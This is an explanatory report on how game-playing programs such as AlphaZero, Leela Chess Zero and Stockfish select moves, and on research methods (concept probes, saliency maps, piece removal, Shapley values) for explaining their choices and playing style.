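# Explaining the moves of superhuman game-playing AI and steering its playing style

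## How a superhuman game program chooses a move

Computer programs now play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) far better than any human. The best known are AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, both from the company DeepMind; Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, two open-source chess programs; and KataGo, an open-source Go program. For each position, a program outputs a move, usually with a numerical estimate of who stands better and a line of expected play. It doesn't explain the idea behind the move, so players have to find that some other way. Because of this gap, one line of research tries to explain the programs' choices, and another tries to change their playing style, for example to make them attack more, while keeping them strong.

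The usual example of a move that needed explaining is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's March 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo, which won the match four games to one, played where most professionals would not have considered playing. Google put the chance of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. How the program arrives at a move determines what kind of explanation this is.

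### One network, two outputs

The core of AlphaZero is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters are adjusted during training. The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move, where 1 is a win, 0 is a draw and −1 is a loss (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The part that computes the probabilities is called the policy network, and the part that computes the prediction is called the value network.

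AlphaGo kept these as two separate networks. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use one shared body with two "heads" on top. The numbers that the body computes between board and output are its activations. Both heads use these activations, so information in them about king safety, for example, could affect the choice of moves, the predicted result, both or neither.

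A policy network can play chess unaided, by always choosing its most probable move. The full program does more than that.

### The search

AlphaZero and Leela feed both outputs into a Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root and a branch for each move. For each branch, it stores the policy's probability for the move (P), the number of times the search has followed that branch (n), and the average of the values found there (Q). *AlphaViT*, a 2024 paper on a related game-playing system, divides the procedure into four steps: select, expand and evaluate, backup, and play.

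In the selection step, the program starts at the root and follows the highest-scoring branch at each position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It runs the network once on that position to get a value and the policy's probabilities for its moves, and adds the position to the tree with those probabilities. In the backup step, it goes back up the path, adding one visit to every branch and updating each branch's average with the value. The value changes sign at every turn, as *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) explains, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If a line reaches the end of the game, the program uses the true result instead of the network's estimate.

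One pass through these three steps is a simulation. AlphaZero ran 800 of them per move in training. After the last simulation, the program plays the root move with the most visits, which may not be the one with the highest average score. A high average over a few visits is weak evidence, and a move gets many visits only if it keeps scoring well as the search continues.

Everything therefore hangs on the score that steers the selection. It has the form

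score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where N is the total number of visits to the position and c is a constant. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) prints the rule in this form, and *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) lists AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero (a later DeepMind system) as users of the same algorithm. Q reflects what the search has found so far. The rest is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has hardly examined, and it shrinks as n grows.

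In an invented example of one step of the rule, the position has three legal moves, the search has made N = 100 visits, and c = 1.5.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.60 × 10 / 71 ≈ 0.13 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 × 0.05 × 10 / 5 = 0.15 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.35 | 26 | 0.05 | 1.5 × 0.35 × 10 / 27 ≈ 0.19 | 0.24 |

The search examines B next, although the policy gave B a probability of only 5%, the lowest of the three. If the next line under B ends in a forced loss (a value of −1), B's average drops from 0.25 to 0, its score falls to about 0.13, and the search examines C next. If B's average holds at 0.25 and the other two averages don't change, B overtakes A in visits within another hundred simulations, and the program plays B. If the search had stopped at 100 visits, the program would have played A.

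The amount of search can change the move, and so can seemingly minor details of the rule. In the original AlphaZero, c grows slowly with the number of visits. Under the formula in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, it increases by about 0.005 after 100 visits and about 0.7 after 20,000, so the growth matters only in long searches. The treatment of unvisited moves matters more. The program in that paper counts them as losses, with Q = −1. With c fixed at 1.5, a move with a policy probability of 0.0001 would then go unsearched for tens of millions of simulations, until its bonus lifted it above a rival worth 0.25. If a shorter search didn't choose that move, the explanation would be that the program never examined it.

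### Self-play

The program learns its policy and value from games it plays against itself. AlphaGo first learned from the games of human experts, but AlphaZero began with random parameters and the rules. In AlphaZero's self-play games, the search chose the moves for both sides, drawing each at random in proportion to how often it had visited that move. The program also mixed random noise into the policy's probabilities at the root, so that the search might explore even moves with a tiny probability.

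For each position the program stored the share of visits that every move had received and, once the game was over, the final result. Training then adjusted the parameters to make the following quantity small:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

(plus a term that keeps the parameters from growing large). Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of it, π(a) is the share of visits that move a received, and p(a) is the probability that the policy gave it. The first part shrinks as the predictions come closer to the results. The second is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal the visit shares. If the invented search above had stopped at 100 visits, the training target would have been 0.70, 0.04 and 0.26 for A, B and C, against the policy's 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, and training would have moved the policy further towards A. If the search had gone on and confirmed B, the target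 for B would have been higher.

In this way the policy learns to predict the search's result without searching, and the next search starts from this better prediction. In chess, the loop produced 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips just to play the games. Leela Chess Zero runs the same kind of loop on the computers of volunteers, who download the latest network and send back games.

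Two features of the training data matter for any explanation. The value network learns to predict the results of games between copies of the program, which may differ from the results under perfect play. Each position is also labeled with the final result of its game, so a position in which a player has just blundered is labeled a win for that player if the opponent later blunders and loses.

### How Stockfish differs

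Stockfish has an older design. Silver and colleagues describe version 8, which AlphaZero played in 2017. It evaluated positions using a weighted sum of hand-written features, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Its alpha-beta search carried values back to the root on the assumption that each side always picks its best reply, and skipped any line that provably could not change the result. Stockfish examined about 70 million chess positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

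Stockfish has changed since then and now evaluates positions with a neural network. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes Stockfish 18 as the strongest chess engine when the paper was written. It evaluates millions of positions a second, which is possible only because its network is small. This is nearly the reverse of AlphaZero's approach, since Stockfish quickly evaluates very many positions instead of spending much more computation on each of comparatively few.

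The two searches also combine their evaluations differently. Alpha-beta uses the value of a single position, the one at the end of the principal variation (the line of best play for both sides), so one misjudgment there can decide the move. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of all the positions it searches below a move, and Silver and colleagues argue that errors therefore tend to cancel. Stockfish's main line at least shows a reader the position that its evaluation came from, but no single line can explain AlphaZero's evaluation in this way.

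### Elo and centipawns

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated D points above an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts human ratings at roughly 500 for weak players and 3000 for the strongest, though the exact numbers vary with the population of players and the rating system.

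Ratings vary even for a single network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports ratings for Leela's policy network playing without search on Lichess, a free chess server. The network reached 2306 in bullet games, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid (three speeds of play). It plays no better with more time on the clock, so the differences presumably come from the opponents in each pool. None of these ratings is superhuman, but Leela is superhuman when it uses search. The newer network design that Monroe and colleagues describe added over 100 Elo points to Leela with search and brought tournament wins against Stockfish.

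Engines measure the advantage in a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Press and Golubev use a Lichess formula to convert a lead of 75 to 125 centipawns, which a master would happily play for, into a winning chance of only about 57 to 61 per cent.

### Three things "why this move?" can mean

Someone who asks why a program played a move may want to know what the network represents, such as whether its activations indicate that the enemy king is in danger. They may also want to know what produced the choice, meaning which parts of the computation would have changed the move if they had been different. Or they may want to know what makes the move good, which is a fact about the game and does not depend on who plays it. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the choice.

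An explanation of a move's merits can be true without being faithful to how the program chose the move. Suppose Stockfish and Leela pick the same move, and a grandmaster points out that it traps a bishop. The remark is true whichever program chose the move. But Stockfish chose it because one line ended in a position with a good evaluation, and Leela chose it because it gathered the most visits. Neither computation may have contained anything corresponding to a trapped bishop, though the remark may still be an excellent lesson. Press and Golubev acknowledge this limit in their own work. Their measure tests whether the chess ideas in an explanation carry over to unseen continuations, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning".

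A network can also represent a winning move without choosing it. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela's network already ranks the winning move first, but the final output prefers another. The network computes these solutions with some look-ahead of its own. A researcher who finds the winning idea in the activations has therefore not yet explained the move the network chose.

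The same puzzles show that an explanation of the network alone can miss why the program chose its move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on these positions, an average of 93.1 per cent of the visits went to the winning move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. As with move B in the table, the policy underrates the winning move, but in 97 per cent of the puzzles the value network rates the position after it higher than the position after the policy's own choice. Once the search has tried the winning move, its higher average value therefore draws more visits to it. Most interpretability work on these programs studies the network alone, because a network is easier to analyse than a tree of thousands of positions. Its findings explain the policy's preference. Whether they also explain the engine's move depends on how often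 the search overrides the policy, which in sharp tactical positions can be nearly every time.

Google's figure of 1 in 10,000 for Move 37 describes how likely a human would be to play it. Hassabis's remark that the stone became useful later concerns the move's merit, judged in hindsight, and doesn't establish the foresight he credits to AlphaGo. The stone would have been just as useful if AlphaGo had rated that part of the board slightly higher for some general reason, without calculating a hundred moves ahead. Determining what produced the choice would require the record of that search (the policy's probability for the move, its visits and its values) and then experiments on the network that supplied the probability and values.

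### Playing style

In this report, a player's style is a tendency, across many positions, to choose the same kind of move when several moves are nearly equal in value. A preference that regularly loses points is better described as a weakness. Each study that measures style has to decide how close in value the moves must be.

A program built only to win can still have a style, because the aim of winning often doesn't determine a single move. Silver and colleagues note the common belief that chess is a draw with best play. If so, every move that keeps the draw has the same true value. A quiet position may have a dozen such moves, so something other than the aim of winning has to determine which one the program plays.

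In an AlphaZero-type program, the policy network can decide between two moves that the search rates equally. If their average values Q stay equal, the search always visits the move with the larger bonus. This evens out the bonuses, which are equal when 1 + n, where n is the number of visits, is proportional to the policy probability P. A move with a probability of 0.60 therefore gets about three times as many visits as a move with 0.20, and the program plays it. Training then sets the policy's target at the same three-to-one ratio. Because the preference doesn't lose games, training doesn't correct it, and it can persist from one generation of the network to the next, even if it began as an accident of the random starting parameters or the early games. Small errors in the value network, such as slightly overrating open positions, can have a similar effect.

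The program's choice of move also depends on what exactly it maximises. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty points. As a result, its moves could look slack to professionals when it was ahead.

The best-known stylistic habit in chess is AlphaZero's "march of the rook's pawn", which Press and Golubev cite from a 2019 work by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. Against a king that has castled kingside, AlphaZero often pushes its h-pawn all the way to h6, where it restricts the king's movement. The push counts as style when two or three quieter moves were just as good, since a different training run might then have produced a program without the habit. When the push is clearly the best move, it only shows that AlphaZero is strong.

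## Finding human concepts in the network's activations

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so its network may not compute anything a player would recognise. The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) argues that, in that case, people could understand faithful explanations of AlphaZero's moves only to a limited extent. The research team was mainly from DeepMind and Google and included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They looked for human concepts with probes, small models that predict a concept, such as king safety, from a network's activations.

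### How a probe works

In the journal version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. "Does the player to move have both bishops?" returns 1 or 0. Mobility returns a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Because a program can compute these functions, nobody has to label positions by hand. Probing then takes four steps:

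1. Compute the concept's value c for a large set of positions.
2. Run the network on each position and record the activations z at one layer. The network itself stays as it is.
3. Fit a linear model, g(z) = w·z + b, that predicts c from z.
4. Compare the model's predictions with the true values on positions that played no part in the fitting.

The third step chooses the weights w that minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

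The second term is a penalty that makes the model sparse by setting many of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses relatively few activations. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and McGrath and colleagues chose the value that gave the best predictions on separate positions. For yes-or-no concepts they passed w·z + b through a logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

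The score for a concept with many possible values is

r² = 1 − Σ (c − g(z))² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores about 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the share of correct answers so that 50 per cent, the result of guessing, scores 0.

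The concept is a function of the board, which is the network's input, so the network can't add information about the concept. It can only rearrange that information so that a weighted sum can extract it. A rise in r² from one layer to the next means the concept has become easier to extract this way.

### What AlphaZero represents, and when it learns it

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps and probed it for two sets of concepts: the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 concepts they programmed themselves. At many points in training, they fitted a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers to map where in the network the concept appears and when. The positions came from 100,000 games drawn at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, with duplicate positions removed. For most concepts, they fitted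 each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000.

Many of the maps look alike. The probe scores poorly on the raw input, and at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, the score rises steeply over roughly the first ten layers and stays level in the later layers.

Some concepts don't follow this pattern. The score for "the opponent threatens mate in one", which requires looking a move ahead, keeps rising through all the layers. Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. Its threat score becomes easier to predict and then harder as AlphaZero gets stronger. One possible reason is that Stockfish 8's hand-written measure of threats is only an approximation, and a stronger player may well assess threats differently.

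The probe's largest errors are also informative. For Stockfish's total score, the best probe sat at layer 10 of the fully trained network. In all 12 of the extreme cases where its prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, Black's queen could be recaptured in an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network has to look ahead a little because AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, whereas Stockfish's search goes deeper until the exchange is over. (Other researchers have since probed networks directly for future moves.)

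These results mostly concern the first half of the network. The team also split the activations into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. Human concepts therefore explain the layers closest to the choice of move least well.

### How the concepts relate to the predicted result

A high probe score doesn't show how a concept relates to the network's outputs. To examine this, the team ran a regression in the opposite direction, predicting the value network's output v from the concepts:

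v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. When c contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled near the textbook values after 128,000 steps. Those values are three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

The team then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, scaled so that their weights were comparable. Material and space were the first to get weights clearly different from zero, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps. Their weights became substantial from about 32,000 steps, which is also when the probes began to detect these concepts. The weights show the order in which the concepts became relevant to the predicted result, v. The article does not report how much of v the six concepts explain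 together, so it is unclear how much of AlphaZero's judgment lies outside them.

"Imbalance" is a bonus for particular combinations of pieces, such as the bishop pair. A probe could read it from the early layers but not from the last layer before the two heads, and its weight in predicting v was close to zero, so the network apparently discards it in later layers. Someone who had probed only an early layer might have concluded that AlphaZero uses imbalance to judge positions.

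### The openings and Kramnik's assessment

AlphaZero's choice of openings changed at about the same time as the concepts appeared. An untrained policy spreads its probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the policy came to favour the usual openings. The combined probability of four standard replies to 1.e4, for instance, rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Human openings instead became more varied over time, from an overwhelming preference for 1.e4 in the earliest recorded games to a wider choice today.

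Training runs that differed only in their random starting parameters sometimes settled on different openings. In the Ruy Lopez, many players now consider 3...a6 and 3...Nf6 (the Berlin Defence) equally good replies for Black. In two of four runs, the trained policy gave the Berlin a probability of 93 and 89 per cent. In the other two, it gave 3...a6 a probability of 89 and 86 per cent. This is good evidence that such preferences can be accidents of training, at least in the policy, since these figures don't include the search.

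Before seeing the study's other results, Kramnik also studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of a single training run. He found that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in exchanges. The version from 32,000 steps beat it in all 100 games. The 64,000-step version then won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. According to Kramnik, the main difference between these two was that the later version evaluated king safety better in unbalanced positions. The 128,000-step version was better still at judging which attacks would work, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material.

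Kramnik's order, with material first and king safety later, matches the regression. His account is a useful check because it comes from the games and not the activations, but it rests on one expert's reading of one training run. He also thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger in every respect, which makes it harder to single out king safety as the cause of its wins.

### The same concepts in Stockfish's network

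In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied Stockfish 14.1 in a similar way. This version could evaluate a position with either its small neural network or the older hand-written function, so they could compare the two on the same 100,000 positions.

The results agree with those for AlphaZero in several respects. The network's piece values are close to the textbook ones, and material matters more than any other concept. The probes were again linear, and they predicted every concept better from the first hidden layer than from the input. The probe's score more than quadrupled for "winnable", which lowers the evaluation in endings known to be hard to win, but hardly changed for space.

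Pálsson and Björnsson also found that a weighted sum of all the hand-written concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. They ranked the concepts by Shapley value, which here is the average improvement in r² when a concept is added to each possible combination of the others. Material had a Shapley value of 0.41 for predicting the network's evaluation and 0.57 for predicting the hand-written evaluation, while king safety had values of 0.02 and 0.09. The values for the network's evaluation add up to about 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with the concepts together explaining less than half of the variation, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact sizes.

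Despite the low figure for king safety, the network seems to assess it in its own way, which a probe for Stockfish's formula largely misses. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions in which the network and the hand-written function disagreed about which side was clearly better. The hand-written function often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately, while the network evaluated the attack more realistically. A low score can therefore come from a poor definition of the concept, which may also have happened with threats in AlphaZero.

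Stockfish's network also recognised forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without any search. This complicates McGrath and colleagues' explanation for AlphaZero's look-ahead, because Stockfish's network learned to detect threats even though its search follows exchanges to the end. The explanation may still hold for the 12 queen positions, since an unfinished exchange isn't the same as a fork, but a network evidently doesn't need AlphaZero's kind of search to learn some look-ahead.

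### Two ways a good score can mislead

A probe may detect a different concept that is correlated with the intended one. Suppose a layer contains only a player's material advantage, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the player's winning chances across the test positions. The best linear probe for winning chances will then reach an r² of 0.8² = 0.64, although the layer contains no separate estimate of them. Such correlations are common in positions from real games, because players who are ahead in material also tend to have more active pieces and safer kings. The same problem affects the regression from concepts to v, which can assign one concept's weight to another concept correlated with it.

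One remedy is to build the positions artificially. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, did this for an AlphaZero-type program that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of pieces. One of their nine concepts was the bridge, a pair of pieces that the opponent can't separate because there are two ways to join them and the opponent can block only one. For each concept they generated 2,500 boards. The boards without the concept had the same statistics as the boards with it, except that the pieces forming the pattern were scattered at random, so a probe couldn't succeed just by counting pieces.

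The other danger is that the probe computes the concept itself instead of finding it in the network's activations. A large enough neural network could learn to detect a check from the raw board, so its success on AlphaZero's activations would be little evidence about AlphaZero. This is the main argument for linear probes, but they can miss concepts that are present. In a 2024 follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers into 32 and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction was almost perfect, so the 32 numbers must have contained the information that White had a queen. Yet as training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting the queen, while a small neural-network probe could still detect it. For heavily compressed networks such as Stockfish's, a low score from a linear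 probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

Researchers use several comparisons to tell how much of a score is due to what the network has learned.

| Comparison | What a high score here would suggest | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the raw input | The concept was already easy to read off the board | McGrath and colleagues; Pálsson and Björnsson in 2023; Lovering and colleagues |
| Probe an untrained network | Random mixing of the input is enough to expose the concept | McGrath and colleagues; Pálsson and Björnsson in 2024 |
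| Replace the concept's values with random labels | The test itself is faulty | McGrath and colleagues |
| Shuffle the cells of every board in the same way | The probe can work out the concept without help from the network | Lovering and colleagues |

The AlphaZero study has the fullest set of controls, and its random-label probes scored zero everywhere. If the labels are drawn afresh for each position, no probe can predict them on new positions, so a zero mainly rules out leaks between the fitting and test sets. The shuffled boards are a better guard against a probe that computes the concept itself, because they keep all the information and destroy only the patterns that matter in Hex. The 2023 Stockfish study compared the network's first hidden layer only with the input, but a randomly initialised layer might also have raised some of the scores.

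None of these comparisons deals with correlated concepts, and none shows that the network uses what the probe finds.

### Does the network use the concept?

In the 2024 study, Pálsson and Björnsson tested how well a probe's accuracy indicates a concept's importance for play. For each of six concepts, they removed every position containing it from the training data and retrained Stockfish's network. Each resulting program played 9,000 games against one trained normally. They used the loss in Elo to measure the concept's importance.

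| Concept missing from training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was deliberately useless, and the loss for it was within the margin of error. Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair in the normal network with almost identical accuracy, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much in play. For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on a network trained without the concept as on the normal one. A network can contain the information that one side has a knight pair even if it had no chance to learn what the pair is worth.

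Across the six concepts, a linear probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the Elo loss. The drop in a neural-network probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from training had a correlation of 0.92. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network didn't improve the correlation. With only six concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level. The ranking of these measures is therefore tentative, but the example of the bishops and knights doesn't depend on it.

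Elo loss is an indirect measure of a network's use of a concept. Removing positions with the bishop pair also removes whatever else is common in them, as Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge. The retrained network did value a second bishop less, as expected. But it is a different network from the one they probed, and the experiment can't show which activations in the original network affected its evaluations.

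Sandmann and colleagues take the move probabilities implied by each layer of Leela's network and calculate how much the moves would change each of Stockfish 8's concepts on average. This measures which concepts a layer's preferred moves promote, so it relates more directly to the choice of move than a probe does. It still can't separate concepts that rise together, since a move that wins a knight may also open lines for the rooks.

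Lovering and colleagues combined their probes with tests of behaviour. They built boards on which the program wins if it answers the opponent's threats as the concept requires and loses otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all the concepts of this kind. It did worse with "dead cells", which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. It wasted a move on one in about a quarter of the tests, and the probes also detected these cells less reliably. A wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided, so training does little to teach the program this concept.

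The program began to improve on the behavioural tests before the probes began to improve. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the right moves first and that the network picks up the concept later, as it learns to predict the moves the search chooses. Until then, a probe of the network would have missed a concept that the full program could already handle. By the end of training the probes and the tests largely agreed, but Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program makes mistakes on the boards where its network fails to represent the concept.

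## Changing the board to see which pieces matter

A probe can find a concept that the network doesn't use. Changing part of the position and running the program again tests more directly whether that part affects the program's choice. In chess this usually means removing a piece and recording how the value or probability of the chosen move changes. The test needs only the program's outputs, so it works on Stockfish as well as on a neural network.

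In an invented example, White has three moves, and the program values them in pawns:

| Board | Move A | Move B | Move C | Program plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Without White's queen | −7.0 | −8.0 | −8.5 | A |
| Without White's knight | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Without a black pawn | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | B |

Removing the queen lowers the value of A by nine pawns, but it lowers B and C just as much, so the program still plays A. Removing the black pawn doesn't change the value of A, yet the program switches to B. If we ranked the pieces by how much removing them lowers the value of A, the queen would come first and the pawn last, even though the choice depends on the pawn and not on the queen.

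Removing a piece also changes several things at once. The knight may protect a square, block a line and count as material, and the table doesn't show which of these made A work.

### Saliency maps for Atari agents

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to networks that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. These agents have policy and value outputs but no search. The ones for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders scored well above human baselines.

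Instead of deleting an object, the team blurred a small patch of the screen, so that the exact position of a ball, say, became uncertain. A grey square would have added edges that were not there before. They then calculated

policy saliency = ½ Σ (u − u′)²

where u and u′ are the policy's raw scores for each action, before and after the blur. For the value network they used half the squared change in its output. Repeating this for patches all over the screen gives a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest regions are those where blurring changes the output most.

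The method passed a test in which the team trained some agents to copy an expert player while a few pixels at the top of the screen showed the expert's most probable action. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. The two kinds of agent seemed to play the same way, but their maps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels were salient for the agents that could use them.

Most of the interpretations had no such check. The Pong agent often won with a shot that its opponent couldn't return, and at first it seemed to be luring the opponent to one side. But in the map, little besides the agent's own paddle was salient before the shot, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of actions that worked against this predictable opponent. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the opponent.

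### What happened when the game itself changed

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with further experiments. They then tested three claims based on saliency maps, using versions of Atari games that let them edit the game's state instead of the pixels.

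In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map highlights the tunnel, but the team's tests didn't support the idea that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel's saliency fell when the team shifted the wall one way and rose when they shifted it the other. It also changed when they mirrored the wall, ball and paddle together.

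The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide through the maze. The team froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent's results worsened by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Enemies had also seemed more salient when they were close to the player. The team found no substantial relation between saliency and distance, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency.

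These results count against the stories told about the maps more than against the maps themselves. The Amidar map correctly marked the score as something the agent's play depended on, but the explanation of how it depended on the score was a guess. The experiments cover one type of agent in two games, so they can't give a general failure rate. They do support Atrey and colleagues' recommendation to treat a saliency map as a source of hypotheses. The team also borrows the term "fat-hand" interventions for changes that unintentionally alter other relevant things, as removing the knight did above.

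In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) later compared five of these methods on four games. They tested whether the maps depend on what the agent has learned and how well the maps match the agent's reasoning, and found that the best method depends on the situation. Researchers still use saliency maps as illustrations, as Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) do for a Pong agent in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

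### Separating one move from the others

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) tries to solve the problem of the queen in the table for board games. In one example, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's queen and rook. The move works because a knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in this, but the older methods mark it because removing it changes the value of every move.

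Their method first turns the values Q of the legal moves into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b))

It then combines two quantities. Specificity, Δp, is the drop in the chosen move's share when the piece disappears. Relevance, K, is high when the removal leaves the other moves' shares unchanged relative to one another:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either is low. For the invented example, the method gives these results:

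| Piece removed | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's queen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White's knight | 0.44 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Black pawn | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The queen drops out, as intended. The relevance term should also lower the pawn's score, because removing the pawn mainly helps another move, but here the score only falls from 0.55 to 0.51. The scores also depend on the unit. If the same values were in centipawns, the exponentials would be so extreme that the knight and the pawn would both score almost exactly 1.

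The pawn belongs in an explanation of why the program chose A, because without it the program would have played B. It makes sense to leave the pawn out when explaining why A is a good move.

To test the method, the team asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move, and took the majority view. The method's scores for Stockfish 10 reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 92 per cent of the time. The two older methods did worse. The method's AUC stayed at 0.92 when the team removed a random piece the experts had considered unimportant.

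They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated 1600 to 2000. The players solved 57 per cent without a map and 72 per cent with the new maps, but only 41 and 25 per cent with the two older kinds. (The text of the paper describes the maps behind the 25 per cent as slightly better than none, which contradicts its own figures.)

Both tests measure whether the map fits the idea behind a good move, not whether it reflects how Stockfish chose the move. Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't mark an empty square as important and considers pieces only one at a time.

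### Removing pieces in every combination

Removing pieces one at a time misses the importance of pieces that duplicate each other. Suppose White's winning chance is 0.8 if either of two pieces guards a certain square and 0.2 if neither does. With both pieces on the board, removing just one leaves the chance at 0.8, so each seems worthless.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) avoids this by calculating Shapley values for pieces, as Pálsson and Björnsson did for concepts. The method starts with only the two kings and adds the other pieces one by one. Each piece's value is the change in White's winning chance when it is added, averaged over every possible order. Whichever guard comes first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.3. The values of all the pieces, plus 0.5 for the bare kings, add up to the engine's estimate for the full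 position.

Many of the boards along the way are illegal, for example because the side to move could capture the king. Spinnato then gives the move to the other side, and if the engine still rejects the board, he counts it as a draw. Both repairs can distort the result, because switching the side to move is itself a large change and the draw value does not come from an engine.

A Shapley value averages over many altered boards, so, as Spinnato warns, it is not the effect of removing that piece from the actual position. In one position that is completely winning for Black, a white pawn gets a value in Black's favour because it blocks White from giving mate on several of the altered boards. The calculation is also slow, with a practical limit of about 14 pieces besides the kings, at roughly five minutes per position.

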